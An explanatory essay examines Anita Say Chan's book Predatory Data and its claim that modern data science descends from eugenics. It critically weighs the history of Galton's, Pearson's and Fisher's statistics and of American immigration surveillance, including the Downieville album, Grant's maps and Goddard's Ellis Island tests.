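# Anita Say Chan's Predatory Data on eugenics, statistics and data science

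## What does Anita Say Chan argue in Predatory Data?

In her book *Predatory Data*, Anita Say Chan argues that today's large-scale data collection and prediction continue practices of the eugenics movement and of the campaigns against immigration that accompanied it. The University of California Press published the peer-reviewed book in January 2025, with a free open-access edition. Chan is a professor of information sciences and media at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where she founded the Community Data Clinic. She works in science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape science and technology.

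### Eugenics

Eugenics was a programme for improving a human population by controlling who has children. The English scientist Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, named it in 1883. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes his goal as "a population consisting entirely of superior men and women". Supporters used what historians call positive eugenics to encourage marriages and births among people they considered "fit", for example through family allowances. They used negative eugenics to prevent births among people they considered "unfit", for example by sterilising them without their consent. Both rested on the belief that ability and character pass from parent to child, and that somebody is competent to grade them.

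Both ideas appear in an argument that Galton published in 1865, eighteen years before he coined the word "eugenics". Chan quotes it in a 2025 article for *The Public Eye*, the magazine of Political Research Associates, a group that studies the American right. Galton complained that welfare damaged the breed by keeping weak and poor people alive, and he looked forward to the results of selection: "what a galaxy of genius might we not create!" Prevention became law in the United States, where fifteen states legalised forced sterilisation between 1907 and 1917, by Chan's count. California sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979, most of them working-class, Latina, Indigenous and Black women in prisons or institutions for disabled people.

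Much of Chan's American material concerns another policy, immigration restriction. Although it affects who has children in a country only indirectly, by controlling who enters, American eugenicists treated it as part of the same task because people they kept out could not add to the nation's heredity.

### The thesis and its terms

Chan uses the term "predatory data" for the systematic abuse of data collection to strengthen the power of those who collect it. The philosopher Dmitry Belyaev (2026), in *Digital Eugenics under the Guise of Neutral Data*, a long review for the *Russian Sociological Review*, places this definition on page 10 of the book. The definition does not mention heredity. A lender's or an advertiser's database could meet it without having origins in the eugenics movement, so the link to eugenics is a separate, historical claim that needs its own evidence.

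Chan also coins the term "techno-eugenics" for eugenic ideas about superior and inferior people in the technology industry. According to Belyaev, she applies it widely, from biometric surveillance to billionaires' public remarks.

In the abstract for the Digital Studies Institute's *Predatory Data* lecture at the University of Michigan, Chan wrote that the "legacy of eugenics" "lives on" in the surveillance and data-driven discrimination of the big technology companies, and promised to show the "throughline" from the nineteenth-century movements to the present. Others have described her thesis more strongly. Publishers Weekly's review of *Predatory Data* says she argues that the data economy is a "direct product" of the eugenics movement. Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a book talk, credited her in *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025) with being the first to draw a "direct line"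 between eugenicists' techniques and big data. "Direct product" implies a closer connection than "legacy", which affects what evidence would prove the claim.

### The introduction and the first three chapters

The introduction of *Predatory Data* (2025) is titled "Civic amputations in the global data economy", and the next three chapters cover immigration, the planned city and the measurement of merit. Belyaev reads these chapters as one story of how eugenic thinking entered modern technology.

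Chan argues that surveillance spreads in stages, which she sets out most compactly in her article for Political Research Associates. First, campaigners describe a group of immigrants as a danger. Officials then set up a registration system for that group alone. As records accumulate, officials cite them as evidence of the danger, whether or not the initial suspicion had any basis. Once the public is used to the system, officials extend it to other people, including citizens.

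Her main example of the early steps is the Page Act of 1875, a federal law that barred women from "any Oriental country" who officials presumed were coming for "immoral labor". Chinese women seeking entry had to submit photographs and documents to prove they were not prostitutes. Chan calls this the world's first biometric, photographic identification system for tracking immigrants across continents, and notes that it was created before passports were in general use. Campaigners had blamed Chinese women for 90 percent of the venereal disease in cities such as San Francisco, a figure she dismisses as impossible. In practice, she writes, the law kept Chinese women out until the middle of the twentieth century.

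The dates fit the later step, from immigrants to everyone else, less well. States began passing sterilisation laws in 1907. The psychologist Henry Goddard tested immigrants at Ellis Island in 1913, and Congress passed the major acts restricting immigration in 1917 and 1924. So measures against citizens in institutions and measures against immigrants grew at the same time for at least a decade. Chan may still be right that the measures against immigrants made those against citizens easier to accept, but the order of events alone cannot establish it.

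The title of the first chapter pairs "race suicide" with a "eugenic information market". Race suicide was the fear that supposedly superior groups would die out as others outnumbered them. The market was literal, as hundreds of American universities were teaching eugenics and publishers found that books about this fear sold well. Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), which warned that immigrants would exterminate the superior American classes, went through eight editions and several translations. Belyaev, drawing on Chan, adds that Grant's book was full of statistical tables and coloured maps of where ethnic groups lived, that members of Congress used the maps to argue for tighter immigration law, and that the publisher, Scribner, boasted of the sales. Data was a means of persuasion as well as control, and Chan sees the same pairing today in an industry that profits both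 from alarm about immigrants and from the tools for tracking them.

The second chapter, "Streamlining's laboratories", is about monitoring and "eugenic design" in the future city. Streamlining means removing whatever slows a system down, which in a population means removing people. Data & Society writes that the eugenics movements used data about marginalised people to fuel racial division "under the guise of streamlining society toward the future". Chan finds the word still in use and quotes the American immigration enforcement agency's stated aim of "streamlining selection and apprehension operations".

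Chan's third chapter is about merit and what she calls cognitive elites. Goddard's examinations at Ellis Island led him to conclude that more than 80 percent of immigrants from outside northern Europe were "feebleminded". As Belyaev summarises Chan's reasoning, the questions made no sense to foreigners, but the scores looked like neutral measurements of something inborn and fixed. If intelligence were like that, inequality would be natural, and public spending on schools or relief would be wasted on people who score low. Chan sees the same reasoning in charities that, influenced by venture philanthropy (giving modelled on venture capital), collect detailed data to pick out "deserving" recipients and exclude the rest. She also finds contempt for the weak among technology leaders, including Peter Thiel, for his doubts about mass higher education, and Elon Musk, for spreading memes in 2023 about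 a "genocide" of white people. The Musk example is stronger, because the fear of white extinction is close to Grant's own theme, whereas one can doubt that university suits most people without holding any view about heredity.

The later chapters cover data work that served the people it described. Examples include the maps of poverty that Jane Addams and her colleagues at Hull House, a Chicago settlement house, published in 1895, and the register of murdered women that activists built in Argentina.

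### When eugenics begins

Chan uses the word "eugenic" for things that predate the eugenics movement. She applies it to the Page Act, which came eight years before Galton coined the term. Belyaev reports that she also discusses projects from the 1850s that mapped San Francisco's Chinese districts as a threat to the city's physical, moral and genetic health. Those projects came three decades before Galton coined the term, and before his first essay on the subject. Chan seems to call an argument eugenic if it treats a group's character as inherited and dangerous, no matter who makes it or when.

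There is a case for using "eugenics" this broadly, since officials who excluded people because of their "blood" were acting on the belief that the eugenicists would later systematise. But it also makes some of the continuity true by definition. If the word is reserved for Galton's programme and the people who took it up, the Page Act is a forerunner of eugenics, and immigration control may have influenced the eugenicists rather than the other way round.

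### Genealogy as a method

Belyaev calls Chan's method a critical genealogy, a history that traces a present practice to its origins to question how people see it today. The method's name and best-known examples come from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote on morality, and Michel Foucault, who wrote on prisons. The historian starts with something that now looks neutral or inevitable and examines where people first did it and what they wanted from it. If their purpose was partisan and the outcome could have been different, the practice no longer looks inevitable. Chan challenges the technology industry's picture of its own rise as "inescapably evolutionary and progress driven", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly.

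Colin Koopman, a philosopher at the University of Oregon, had already written a history of this type in *From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit* (2023). He compared Galton with the Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, another early data technologist, to show both the assumptions behind present-day data and a different way of relating to it. Chan uses Hull House for the same purpose, and the existence of such an alternative at the time is good evidence that the path taken was a choice.

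A genealogy cannot settle whether a practice is wrong now. Astronomy, for example, grew up alongside astrology and is no worse for it. To argue from a bad origin to a present fault, one has to show that something from that origin still affects the practice, so the phrase "direct line" needs close examination.

### Five things a "direct line" can mean

A link between eugenics and statistics can mean that the same people worked on both. In Science Focus' *Subhadra Das on the history of scientific racism*, the historian Subhadra Das gives the example of Karl Pearson, a professor of statistics at University College London who took the chair of eugenics that Galton had funded there in his will. Biography can prove this kind of link beyond doubt, but only for the lifetimes of the people involved.

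It can mean that a technique survived. Galton wanted to know why the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents, a pattern now known as regression to the mean. He found that the children's shift towards the average was proportional to their parents' distance from it, and Literary Hub's *From Eugenics to Targeted Advertising* identifies his calculation with today's linear regression. Fitting a straight line to house prices uses a descendant of his method and involves no judgement about human worth.

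Ideas can also pass down through institutions. *Eugenics at Stanford University*, a digital gallery supported by the university's own centres, documents administrators and professors who used their positions to endorse eugenics, including the university's first president, David Starr Jordan. Staff who later worked at the same university could have been influenced by these ideas, but their working there doesn't establish that they were.

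A fourth meaning is that the purpose has stayed the same while the tools have changed. Chan compares the Page Act of 1875 with CBP Home, an app the American government uses to ask undocumented immigrants to register and leave, with the prospect of returning legally. Both sort migrants into good and bad and make the migrants supply the proof. She offers no evidence that the app's designers knew of the earlier system, but her claim that the two share a purpose doesn't require it.

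Finally, the phrase can mean only that two things look alike. In *An Excerpt from Predatory Data*, Chan discusses COMPAS, software that judges in several American states have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It overestimated the risk for Black people and underestimated it for white people. She argues more generally that prediction systems recommend whatever is most probable in their data, so they favour majorities and dominant views, and so return to the "probable world terms of techno-eugenicists". The likeness is real for COMPAS, whose errors disadvantaged a group that eugenicists also ranked low. It is strained for prediction in general, because the fault of these systems is to steer everyone towards the typical, whereas Galton had little regard for the average person and wanted to breed the exceptional.

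Of the five links, Chan asserts continuity of purpose most firmly. In her article for Political Research Associates, she writes that the present American government "builds from this 19th-century movement's playbook". She also asserts continuity of technique, but the techniques she lists are administrative instruments rather than statistical formulas: photographic identification, biometric databases, intelligence tests and the national tracking of people's movements. On institutions, she holds that today's immigration system developed out of those instruments, and Belyaev reports that she traces eugenics as a respected discipline through Harvard, Northwestern and Berkeley. She draws resemblances throughout, often in the same sentence as a stronger claim. She relies least on the link through people, presenting Galton as both statistician and eugenicist but not tracing a chain of successors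 from him to Silicon Valley.

The space she gives to the statisticians follows from this. In the article, where she retells the book's history over four pages, Galton gets one paragraph, while Pearson, Jordan and Ronald Fisher, the statistician and eugenicist of the next generation, do not appear. Belyaev reviews the book chapter by chapter and mentions only Galton of the four, as a pioneer of correlation and regression. Neither text covers everything in the book, so the other three may well appear in it. But the book's emphasis is on American immigration control, and according to New Books Network's interview with Anita Say Chan on *Predatory Data*, half of it is about community-led data projects.

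## What did eugenics have to do with the statistics of Galton, Pearson and Fisher?

The statisticians' own papers show more clearly than Chan's book how closely eugenics and statistics developed together. Galton and Pearson developed regression and correlation largely to study human heredity, and both used the results to argue for selective breeding. Fisher's methods had more mixed origins. All three also built on mathematics that astronomers had developed for other purposes.

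### Mathematics from astronomy

Astronomers around 1800 had many inconsistent observations of the same comet or planet and needed a single orbit. Adrien-Marie Legendre published a solution, the method of least squares, in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss developed the theory behind it. The method finds the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the observations. Statisticians still fit regression lines this way. Astronomers also knew that measurements cluster around the true value in a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution.

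The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied this curve to people in the 1830s and 1840s. He found that human measurements follow roughly the same pattern as errors, and he treated the average man as the true type and individuals as imperfect copies. Galton adopted the curve, which he still called the "law of frequency of error" in 1886, but he was interested in the deviations rather than the average.

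### Galton's tall parents

Galton wanted to know how much of a parent's exceptional quality children inherit. He began with sweet peas, sending friends around Britain packets of seeds that he had sorted by weight. Large seeds produced peas smaller than themselves, and very small seeds produced larger ones. Galton wrote in *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) that he was "caring only for the seeds as means of throwing light on heredity in man". To get human evidence, he offered prizes for family records, which gave him the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples.

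He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, then averaged each couple into a "mid-parent". The general average was 68¼ inches. Children deviated from it in the same direction as their mid-parent, but on average only two-thirds as far:

child's expected deviation = ⅔ × mid-parent's deviation

If a couple's mid-parent height is 3 inches above average, at 71¼ inches, the best prediction for their children is 2 inches above average, at 70¼. The same rule applies to short parents. In Galton's table, the 68 children of mid-parents around 70½ inches had a median height of 69½, while the 66 children of mid-parents around 65½ inches had a median of 66.7. Individual children's heights varied widely around these medians.

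Galton explained regression by ancestry. He thought children inherit partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group, so the parents' peculiarity is diluted like wine with water. But when he read his own table from children to parents, he found that people 3 inches above average height had mid-parents only 1 inch above. Dilution can't easily explain this, because children don't contribute to their parents' heredity. Regression appears whenever two quantities are imperfectly related, whichever comes first, because an extreme value of one usually owes something to causes that don't affect the other. Galton partly saw this, noting that exceptional people more often have fairly ordinary parents than exceptional ones because ordinary parents are so numerous. By 1889, in *Natural Inheritance*, he was calling regression "theoretically a necessary fact".

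He also worked out why regression doesn't make everyone average. Half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the general average, and half the children of similar parents lay within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. Averaging two parents halves the squared spread, and regression shrinks what remains, but the differences among children of similar parents restore the total:

(⅔)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5² ≈ 1.7²

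Galton's law of regression had mixed implications for selective breeding. It "tells heavily against the full hereditary transmission of any gift", he wrote, though it levied the same "succession-tax" on bad qualities as on good ones. He insisted that a gifted couple was still much more likely than a mediocre couple to have gifted children. With this law, eugenicists could calculate how much choosing the parents would change the children.

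This argument has a gap. Galton chose height partly because upbringing affects it little. He then extended the law to gifts, which upbringing may affect a great deal, and the paper contains no measurements of gifts.

### From regression to correlation

When Galton drew lines through equal entries in his table, the lines formed ellipses. He restated the problem in terms "disentangled from all reference to heredity" and sent it to J. Hamilton Dickson, a Cambridge mathematician, who derived nearly the same ratios by pure mathematics. From then on, anyone could use the mathematics without having a view on heredity.

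The two slopes in the height data, two-thirds from parents to children and one-third from children to parents, differ only because mid-parent heights vary less than individual heights. If we measure each in units of its own spread, both slopes equal the correlation, about 0.47 (the square root of ⅔ × ⅓).

Galton defined correlation in 1888, in *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*. He called two organs correlated when variations in one generally accompany variations in the other in the same direction, and he attributed this to causes that influence both. He had been examining Alphonse Bertillon's police system for identifying criminals by their body measurements. Correlation matters in such a system because recording both height and forearm length adds little if one mostly follows the other. Zorich, in *Francis Galton, December 1888*, argues from Galton's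 writings that he reached the idea gradually, through several projects, rather than in a flash on a country walk, as the popular story has it.

By his own account, Galton's interest in eugenics came before his statistical work. In his lecture *Probability, the Foundation of Eugenics*, he recalled that the idea of improving the human breed had been too far ahead of the public, "so I had to wait". In the meantime he worked on "collateral problems", especially how to measure faculties that vary across a large population. This is good evidence of his motive, but he was by then in his eighties and promoting eugenics, which gave him a reason to describe his career that way.

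### Pearson's schoolchildren

Karl Pearson wanted to put numbers on heredity across a whole nation, including the heredity of mind and character. In 1896 he gave correlation its standard formula in *The Mathematical Theory of Evolution*, in a paper on inheritance and selection:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two measurements in each pair, such as the heights of two brothers, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Multiplying the two deviations from average gives a product that is positive if both brothers are tall or both are short, and negative if one is tall and the other short. Adding up the products and dividing by the combined spread gives a number between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on the units. The French scientist Auguste Bravais had already used the sum of products in the 1840s, in work on errors of observation. In his textbook *An Introduction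 to the theory of statistics*, Udny Yule credits Bravais but notes that he had no symbol for the coefficient.

Pearson knew that the correlation coefficient was useful far beyond heredity. In a 1907 lecture, *Scope and Importance to the State of the Science of National Eugenics* (Pearson, 1911), he gave correlations of 0.98 between the right and left thigh bones, 0.60 between vaccination and recovery from smallpox, and 0.27 between high air pressure in Portugal and low air pressure in Norway.

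Pearson's best-known eugenic use of correlation relied on teachers' descriptions of the bodies, minds and characters of pairs of siblings in their charge. About 6,000 forms went out to teachers, according to *Heritage of Intellect*, a 1903 newspaper report. Siblings' physical traits correlated at between 0.5 and 0.6, and Pearson found that the teachers' ratings of mental traits correlated just as strongly. He concluded that people inherit character and temperament about as strongly as physique.

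The conclusion doesn't follow, because siblings usually share a home as well as ancestors, with the same parents, family income and language, and often the same school. If siblings share half of the inherited variation in a trait, a correlation of 0.5 would appear if heredity explained all the variation and the home none. It would also appear if heredity explained 40 percent and the shared home 30 percent, because half of 0.4, plus 0.3, is 0.5. Pearson reasoned that the home cannot give two brothers the same eye colour, so an equal correlation in temper must also come from heredity, but equal correlations can have different causes. The ratings may also be biased, because a teacher who knows that two pupils are brothers may expect them to be alike.

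Pearson gave an answer in a 1910 lecture, *Nature and Nurture, the Problem of the Future*. He compared the correlations between close relatives, which averaged about 0.5, with those between children's traits and conditions such as sanitation, clothing and parents' habits, which averaged about 0.03. He treated ancestry as at least ten times as powerful as environment. The comparison is lopsided because the figure for relatives includes everything they share, while the other covers a few conditions, one at a time, and leaves out most of what parents teach their children.

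Pearson understood that correlation does not prove causation, but he applied that caution to an environmental explanation and not to his own hereditary one. Social workers had found much alcoholism among the parents of "feeble-minded" children and blamed drink. Pearson (1912), in *The Groundwork of Eugenics*, pointed out that the parents of normal children drank too, and that both drink and disability might come from a common weakness in the family. "Association is not necessarily causation", he wrote. In the same sentence he warned against wasting energy on the fight against alcohol that should go to "the extermination of the degenerate stocks themselves".

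Pearson concluded that education and charity could not make up for breeding. In the 1903 lecture on his school data, he said that Britain was "ceasing as a nation to breed intelligence", and Galton later quoted the passage as part of an important step towards eugenics. In 1907 Pearson called for a conscious "purification of the state and race" to replace natural selection, which in his view hospitals and charity had weakened. He denied wanting less sympathy for the weak, but he wanted it organised to serve "racial efficiency".

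Pearson also thought that nobody could have studied eugenics properly before the recent advances in statistics. Historians dispute whether eugenics in turn shaped the mathematics. In *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, the historian Eileen Magnello argues for treating the two as separate.

### Jewish children in London

Of the three, Pearson came closest to Chan's own subject, immigration control, in his study of Jewish immigrants. He and Margaret Moul began publishing it in 1925 in the *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal he had just founded. They had begun collecting the data around 1910 at the Jews' Free School in East London. They asked whether a crowded country should allow "indiscriminate immigration", and concluded that the "alien Jewish population is somewhat inferior physically and mentally to the native population".

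The statisticians Delzell and Poliak (2012) reviewed the study's design in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics*. Pearson and Moul examined children at one school and generalised to all Jewish immigrants. They examined no non-Jewish children and relied on other people's studies for comparison, some done five to ten years apart from theirs. Teachers rated the children's intelligence on Pearson's scale, which he maintained measured inborn ability, and many of the children came from homes where English was not the main language.

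Pearson and Moul also treated evidence differently depending on whether it supported excluding immigrants. In London figures from 1901 to 1906, tuberculosis killed 13.3 in 10,000 Jews and 17.9 in 10,000 non-Jews. They objected that these figures came from a single borough, then countered with higher death rates among Jews in two Polish towns, without giving figures for non-Jews there. When they tested whether children of literate parents were more intelligent, they found only a slight relation and concluded that illiteracy mostly reflected a lack of schooling. That reasonable conclusion counted against a literacy test for immigrants, but they immediately offered another ground for exclusion, asking, "Can an illiterate man make a good citizen?"

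Pearson and Moul also found the Jewish children worse dressed and took this as a sign of a lower standard of living, without asking how the families used their money. The chapter *Statistical Prejudice* suggests that if the families had similar incomes, the parents may have been saving the money or spending it on education instead. It adds that eugenicists elsewhere treated such thrift as a mark of superior stock.

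Such objections date back to at least the 1920s. In 1927, Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes tested Jewish and non-Jewish children of similar social class at several schools that both groups attended. Delzell and Poliak report that the Jewish children did better in many categories, both on standardised tests and on Pearson's scale.

Even a sound average would not have justified the policy. Pearson and Moul admitted that some of the children had done brilliantly and that a country could set a standard for each applicant. They still argued for taking race into account, because no cattle breeder buys a whole herd for the sake of one or two fine animals. But an immigration officer can examine applicants individually and doesn't have to admit them as a group.

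### Fisher's variance

Ronald Fisher's first major question was how heredity works. Gregor Mendel had shown that peas inherit separate factors, now called genes, that make a plant tall or short. Pearson's school measured traits that vary smoothly, like human height, and Pearson had found that a simple Mendelian model gave correlations between relatives that were too low. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, Fisher (1918) reconciled Mendel's factors with Pearson's measurements. If many factors each add or subtract a little, their sum follows the normal curve, and relatives resemble one another about as much as Pearson had measured.

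To do this, Fisher needed a measure of variation that he could add across causes. If two independent causes would produce standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ on their own, together they produce √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Because only the squares add, he worked with the square of the standard deviation and named it the variance. This let him divide the variance among causes in percentages. If fathers' and sons' heights correlate at 0.5, for example, the father's height accounts for 0.5², or a quarter, of the variance in sons' heights.

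Fisher applied this to Pearson's family measurements and attributed 54 percent of the variance in height to ancestry. He attributed the other 46 percent, the variance among children of the same parents, to each child receiving a different selection of the parents' hereditary factors. This left nothing for environment, and he thought it very unlikely that as much as 5 percent of the variance came from "causes not heritable".

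This estimate has the same weakness as Pearson's. Siblings correlated slightly more than parents and children did, at 0.54 against 0.51. Fisher attributed the excess to dominance, the masking of one version of a factor by another, which makes siblings more alike than parents and children. Growing up in the same home at the same time would also make siblings more alike, but he modelled the environment as a random disturbance that can only lower correlations. Another warning sign was that his three estimates of the share of variance left after removing environmental effects averaged 1.048. The share cannot exceed 1, so he set it to exactly 1.

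The 1918 paper is about heights, arm spans and forearms, and does not rank people. But Fisher invited close scrutiny of the result because of "the practical importance of the predominant influence of natural inheritance". That importance is clear from a eugenic point of view, because if differences between people are almost wholly heritable, the way to change a population is to choose who becomes a parent rather than to improve its surroundings.

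In 1919 Fisher joined Rothamsted, an agricultural research station north of London, where he split variance to separate the effects of fertiliser from those of soil and weather. He also had researchers assign treatments to plots randomly, so that better soil would not systematically favour one treatment. Randomised experiments, now standard in medicine and website testing, owe much to this work. They also solve the problem that the sibling studies could not, because chance breaks the link between the cause under study and everything that normally accompanies it, but researchers cannot randomly assign children to parents.

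### Class and fertility in Fisher's 1930 book

Fisher stated his eugenic views most fully in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), a founding work of modern evolutionary theory. The last five of its twelve chapters are about human societies and set out a theory of why civilisations decay.

Fisher argued that able people tend to rise in society, and that people from small families do too, because their parents can spend more on each child. He believed that both ability and a tendency to have few children are inherited, and that the two traits combine in the upper classes, where people who have risen for either reason marry one another. He concluded that the most able families become the least fertile over generations, so ability becomes rarer in society. He proposed a family allowance in proportion to the parents' income, so that a well-paid couple would not lose their standing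 by having more children.

The reasoning is ingenious and continuous with the biology in the rest of the book, but each step needs its own evidence. Pearson's 1907 lecture gives a correlation of only 0.21 between the sizes of mothers' and daughters' families, and some of that may come from daughters learning from their mothers how many children to want. Fisher also had to assume that class differences in achievement largely reflect heredity. In his own theory, though, children from small families rise in class because their parents can spend more on them, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

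### Irises in the *Annals of Eugenics*

Fisher's discriminant method has the most direct link to machine learning. *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (Fisher, 1936) introduced it in the journal that Pearson had founded, but the problem was botanical. Fisher used data that the botanist Edgar Anderson had collected on 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The four measurements of each flower were the length and width of its sepals and petals.

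The method combines the four measurements into one score:

X = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + λ₄x₄

Fisher looked for the weights λ that make the difference between two species' average scores as large as possible relative to the spread of scores within a species. A measurement is useful if the species differ on it and flowers of the same species do not. Petal length, for example, averages 1.5 cm in *Iris setosa* and 4.3 cm in *Iris versicolor*. The calculation also allows for correlation, so that two measurements with much the same information are not counted twice. To classify a new flower, one calculates its score and picks the species with the nearest average score.

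Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, finds that Fisher's method misclassifies only two of the 150 iris flowers. This somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the weights were calculated from the same flowers. A version of the rule that uses only the two sepal measurements classifies 117 correctly. Mardia considers Fisher's work integral to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Teachers of machine learning still use the iris data as a first exercise.

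The iris problem itself contains no eugenic argument. Fisher saw the method as general, and in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938) he suggested using it to tell apart species, the sexes, or plants with "more or less desirable progeny". The method needs somebody to define the groups beforehand. A botanist can check an iris's species by other means, such as breeding it, but eugenicists had no comparable check on who was "fit". A rule built from their labels would therefore have reproduced their judgement, however accurately it sorted people.

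## What evidence ties American eugenics to data collection and to Stanford?

American eugenicists collected information about named people and used it to argue about who should enter the country or have children. The largest collection belonged to the Eugenics Record Office, which the biologist Charles Davenport opened at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910. Field workers visited asylums, prisons and homes to draw up family trees, and clerks filed hundreds of thousands of index cards by trait. The data was eugenic because Davenport's staff traced traits through families in order to advise on who should marry. Chan's main cases concern immigrants and are harder to classify as eugenic.

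### The Downieville album

A small red ledger from Downieville, a former gold-mining town in the mountains north-east of Sacramento, contains 176 photographs of Chinese men and women who lived in and around the town. An article excerpted on Bunk, a history site, describes its first pages as a constable's miscellaneous notes. Next is an index of names headed "Chinese Photographed by DD Beatty at Downieville Feb 20th, 1894". The photographs follow, two to a page, most with a name, age, height, occupation, place of residence and identifying marks, such as a crooked little finger or a mole under the ear.

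Accounts differ on whose book it was. The Online Archive of California's *Photograph Album of Chinese Men and Women in Sierra County, 1890-1930* credits John T. Mason, a justice of the peace. The historian Erika Lee (2017), in *National Library Week*, calls it Beatty's journal and describes him as a federal immigration inspector. Francisco, in *A Land of Shadows*, says Beatty's exact duties are unknown but has no doubt that he was carrying out surveillance. Whoever kept the book continued to update it. Lee gives the example of Ung Gook, a 55-year-old housekeeper with "no marks" on her face. In 1900, somebody wrote beside her entry, "Gone to China for good."

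Lee connects the album with the Geary Act of 1892, which made Chinese immigrants register with the federal government. Most Chinese residents refused to register while they challenged the law in court, and they lost in May 1893. Congress then reopened registration until May 1894 and required a photograph on each certificate. Beatty took his photographs within that period, which supports Lee's connection, and the details beside them closely match those on the certificates.

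So the album very probably came out of the enforcement of Chinese exclusion. It sometimes notes family relationships, but nobody used it to trace abilities or defects from parents to children. American eugenicists also had no organisation at the time. *Power of Racial Mapping* notes that historians often recognise the American Breeders' Association, founded only in 1903, as the country's first eugenic body.

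Another excerpt on Bunk takes the opposing view. It treats immigration restriction as part of a government effort to preserve "white racial fitness and hierarchy", and cites Davenport's call for states to increase desirable traits. But its Californian examples are laws from 1913 and 1920 that stopped Asian immigrants from owning farmland. By then eugenicists were well organised and could have influenced legislators.

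In the 1890s, anti-Asian politics more plausibly influenced eugenics than the other way round. In the issue of the Political Research Associates magazine that carries Chan's article, the anthropologist Sophie Bjork-James writes that the sociologist Edward Ross coined the phrase "race suicide" with immigration from Asia in mind. He published the phrase in 1901, the year after Stanford forced him out, partly over a speech against Asian immigration. A campaign against Asian labour thus helped give the eugenics movement one of its best-known slogans.

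According to Publishers Weekly, Chan says that Downieville's Chinese residents were the first population monitored through data collection, and that eugenicists who controlled public policy had them watched from 1890 to 1930. None of this holds up well. Virginia made free Black people register with local officials from 1793, and clerks recorded their age, colour and height. Chan herself dates the start of the Page Act's identification system to 1875. The years 1890 to 1930 are the range of dates in the album, and most of the photographs are from 1894. Belyaev describes a more modest claim by Chan, that the ledger was a prototype of the modern database of unwanted people, which is much easier to defend.

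### Immigration records and city maps today

In her 2025 article for Political Research Associates, Chan compares the early registration of Chinese immigrants with the American government's current systems. The software company Palantir has a $30 million contract to build one of them, ImmigrationOS, for the immigration enforcement agency. It would combine tax filings, social security numbers and immigration status into profiles that officials could use to choose people for detention and deportation. Chan also cites reports from May 2025 that the government was talking with Palantir about a similar database of citizens. This would fit her argument that surveillance of immigrants spreads to everyone else, though talks are weaker evidence than a working database would be.

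The resemblance to Downieville is close. The album linked a list of names to photographs and notes on people's movements, so an officer could look someone up and decide whether they had a right to stay. Lee draws a similar comparison with the registration system the government set up for visitors from mainly Muslim countries after the September 2001 attacks. The legal scholar Laura Moy, in *Measured as Criminals and Labeled as Tea*, describes a massive government apparatus to enforce Chinese exclusion, which remained federal law in some form for most of a century. This is good evidence for continuity in immigration enforcement, but a reader can accept all of it without linking it to eugenics.

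Chan also connects eugenics with "smart cities", which use sensors and data to manage streets and services. According to Publishers Weekly, she argues that eugenicists wanted to design "purified" lifestyles for elites by removing "anomalies". A map of Chinatown that San Francisco published in 1885 gives her argument some historical support. It coloured each building by its use, with separate colours for gambling, opium and prostitution, and was part of a report hostile to the people who lived there. A modern city that maps one group's homes in order to clear them would be doing something similar. But using sensors to time traffic lights doesn't remove anybody, so the comparison has to be made for each system separately.

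### Madison Grant's maps

Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race* was openly eugenic, unlike the Downieville album. Grant, a New York lawyer, divided Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races by skull shape, height and colouring. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's entry *The Passing of the Great Race*, he wanted American laws to reduce the number of people he considered inferior to the Nordics. His biographer, Jonathan Spiro, credits him with combining existing racist and pseudoscientific claims in prose that ordinary readers could follow. Former presidents praised the book.

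According to Belyaev, members of Congress used Grant's maps, which showed where he believed each race had lived and spread since prehistory. Grant based the maps on theories about ancient migrations rather than on any count of people, so they made a speculative history look like a survey. He also had more direct access to Congress as an adviser to Albert Johnson, who chaired the House immigration committee and was the main sponsor of the 1924 immigration act.

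John B. Trevor, a lawyer who had worked on Wall Street alongside Grant and then served in military intelligence, used real population figures. Pioneer Works' *Cartophilia* describes his 1919 "Ethnic Map of New York" and says he shaped immigration policy for decades without ever winning public office. For the 1924 act, Trevor gave Johnson's committee a calculation based on the census. Southern and eastern Europeans' share of the places under the existing quotas was much larger than their share of the American population, and he used the difference to justify cutting their quotas. Trevor's calculation is better evidence than Grant's maps for Chan's claim that eugenicists used data to restrict immigration, because his figures affected the formula in the law. Congress set each country's quota at 2 percent of the people born there who had been living in the United States in 1890, before most southern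 and eastern Europeans arrived.

### Goddard at Ellis Island

Chan applies Henry Goddard's figure of over 80 percent "feebleminded" to all immigrants from outside northern Europe, but Goddard's report, *Mental Tests and the Immigrant* (1917), describes a much smaller group. In 1913 two of his assistants spent about ten weeks at Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour. Government doctors had already removed the people they recognised as mentally defective. To balance this, the assistants passed over anyone who seemed obviously normal and tested people from the group in between.

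| Group | People tested | Scored as "feeble-minded" |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 35 | 83% |
| Hungarians | 22 | 80% |
| Italians | 50 | 79% |
| Russians | 45 | 87% |

The figure of about 80 percent refers to 152 people whom the assistants had picked by eye, at a time when around a million immigrants arrived each year. "Feeble-minded" meant scoring below the level Goddard expected of a twelve-year-old. Tired people who had just crossed an ocean had to give the date and produce sixty words in three minutes, among other tasks, while working through an interpreter.

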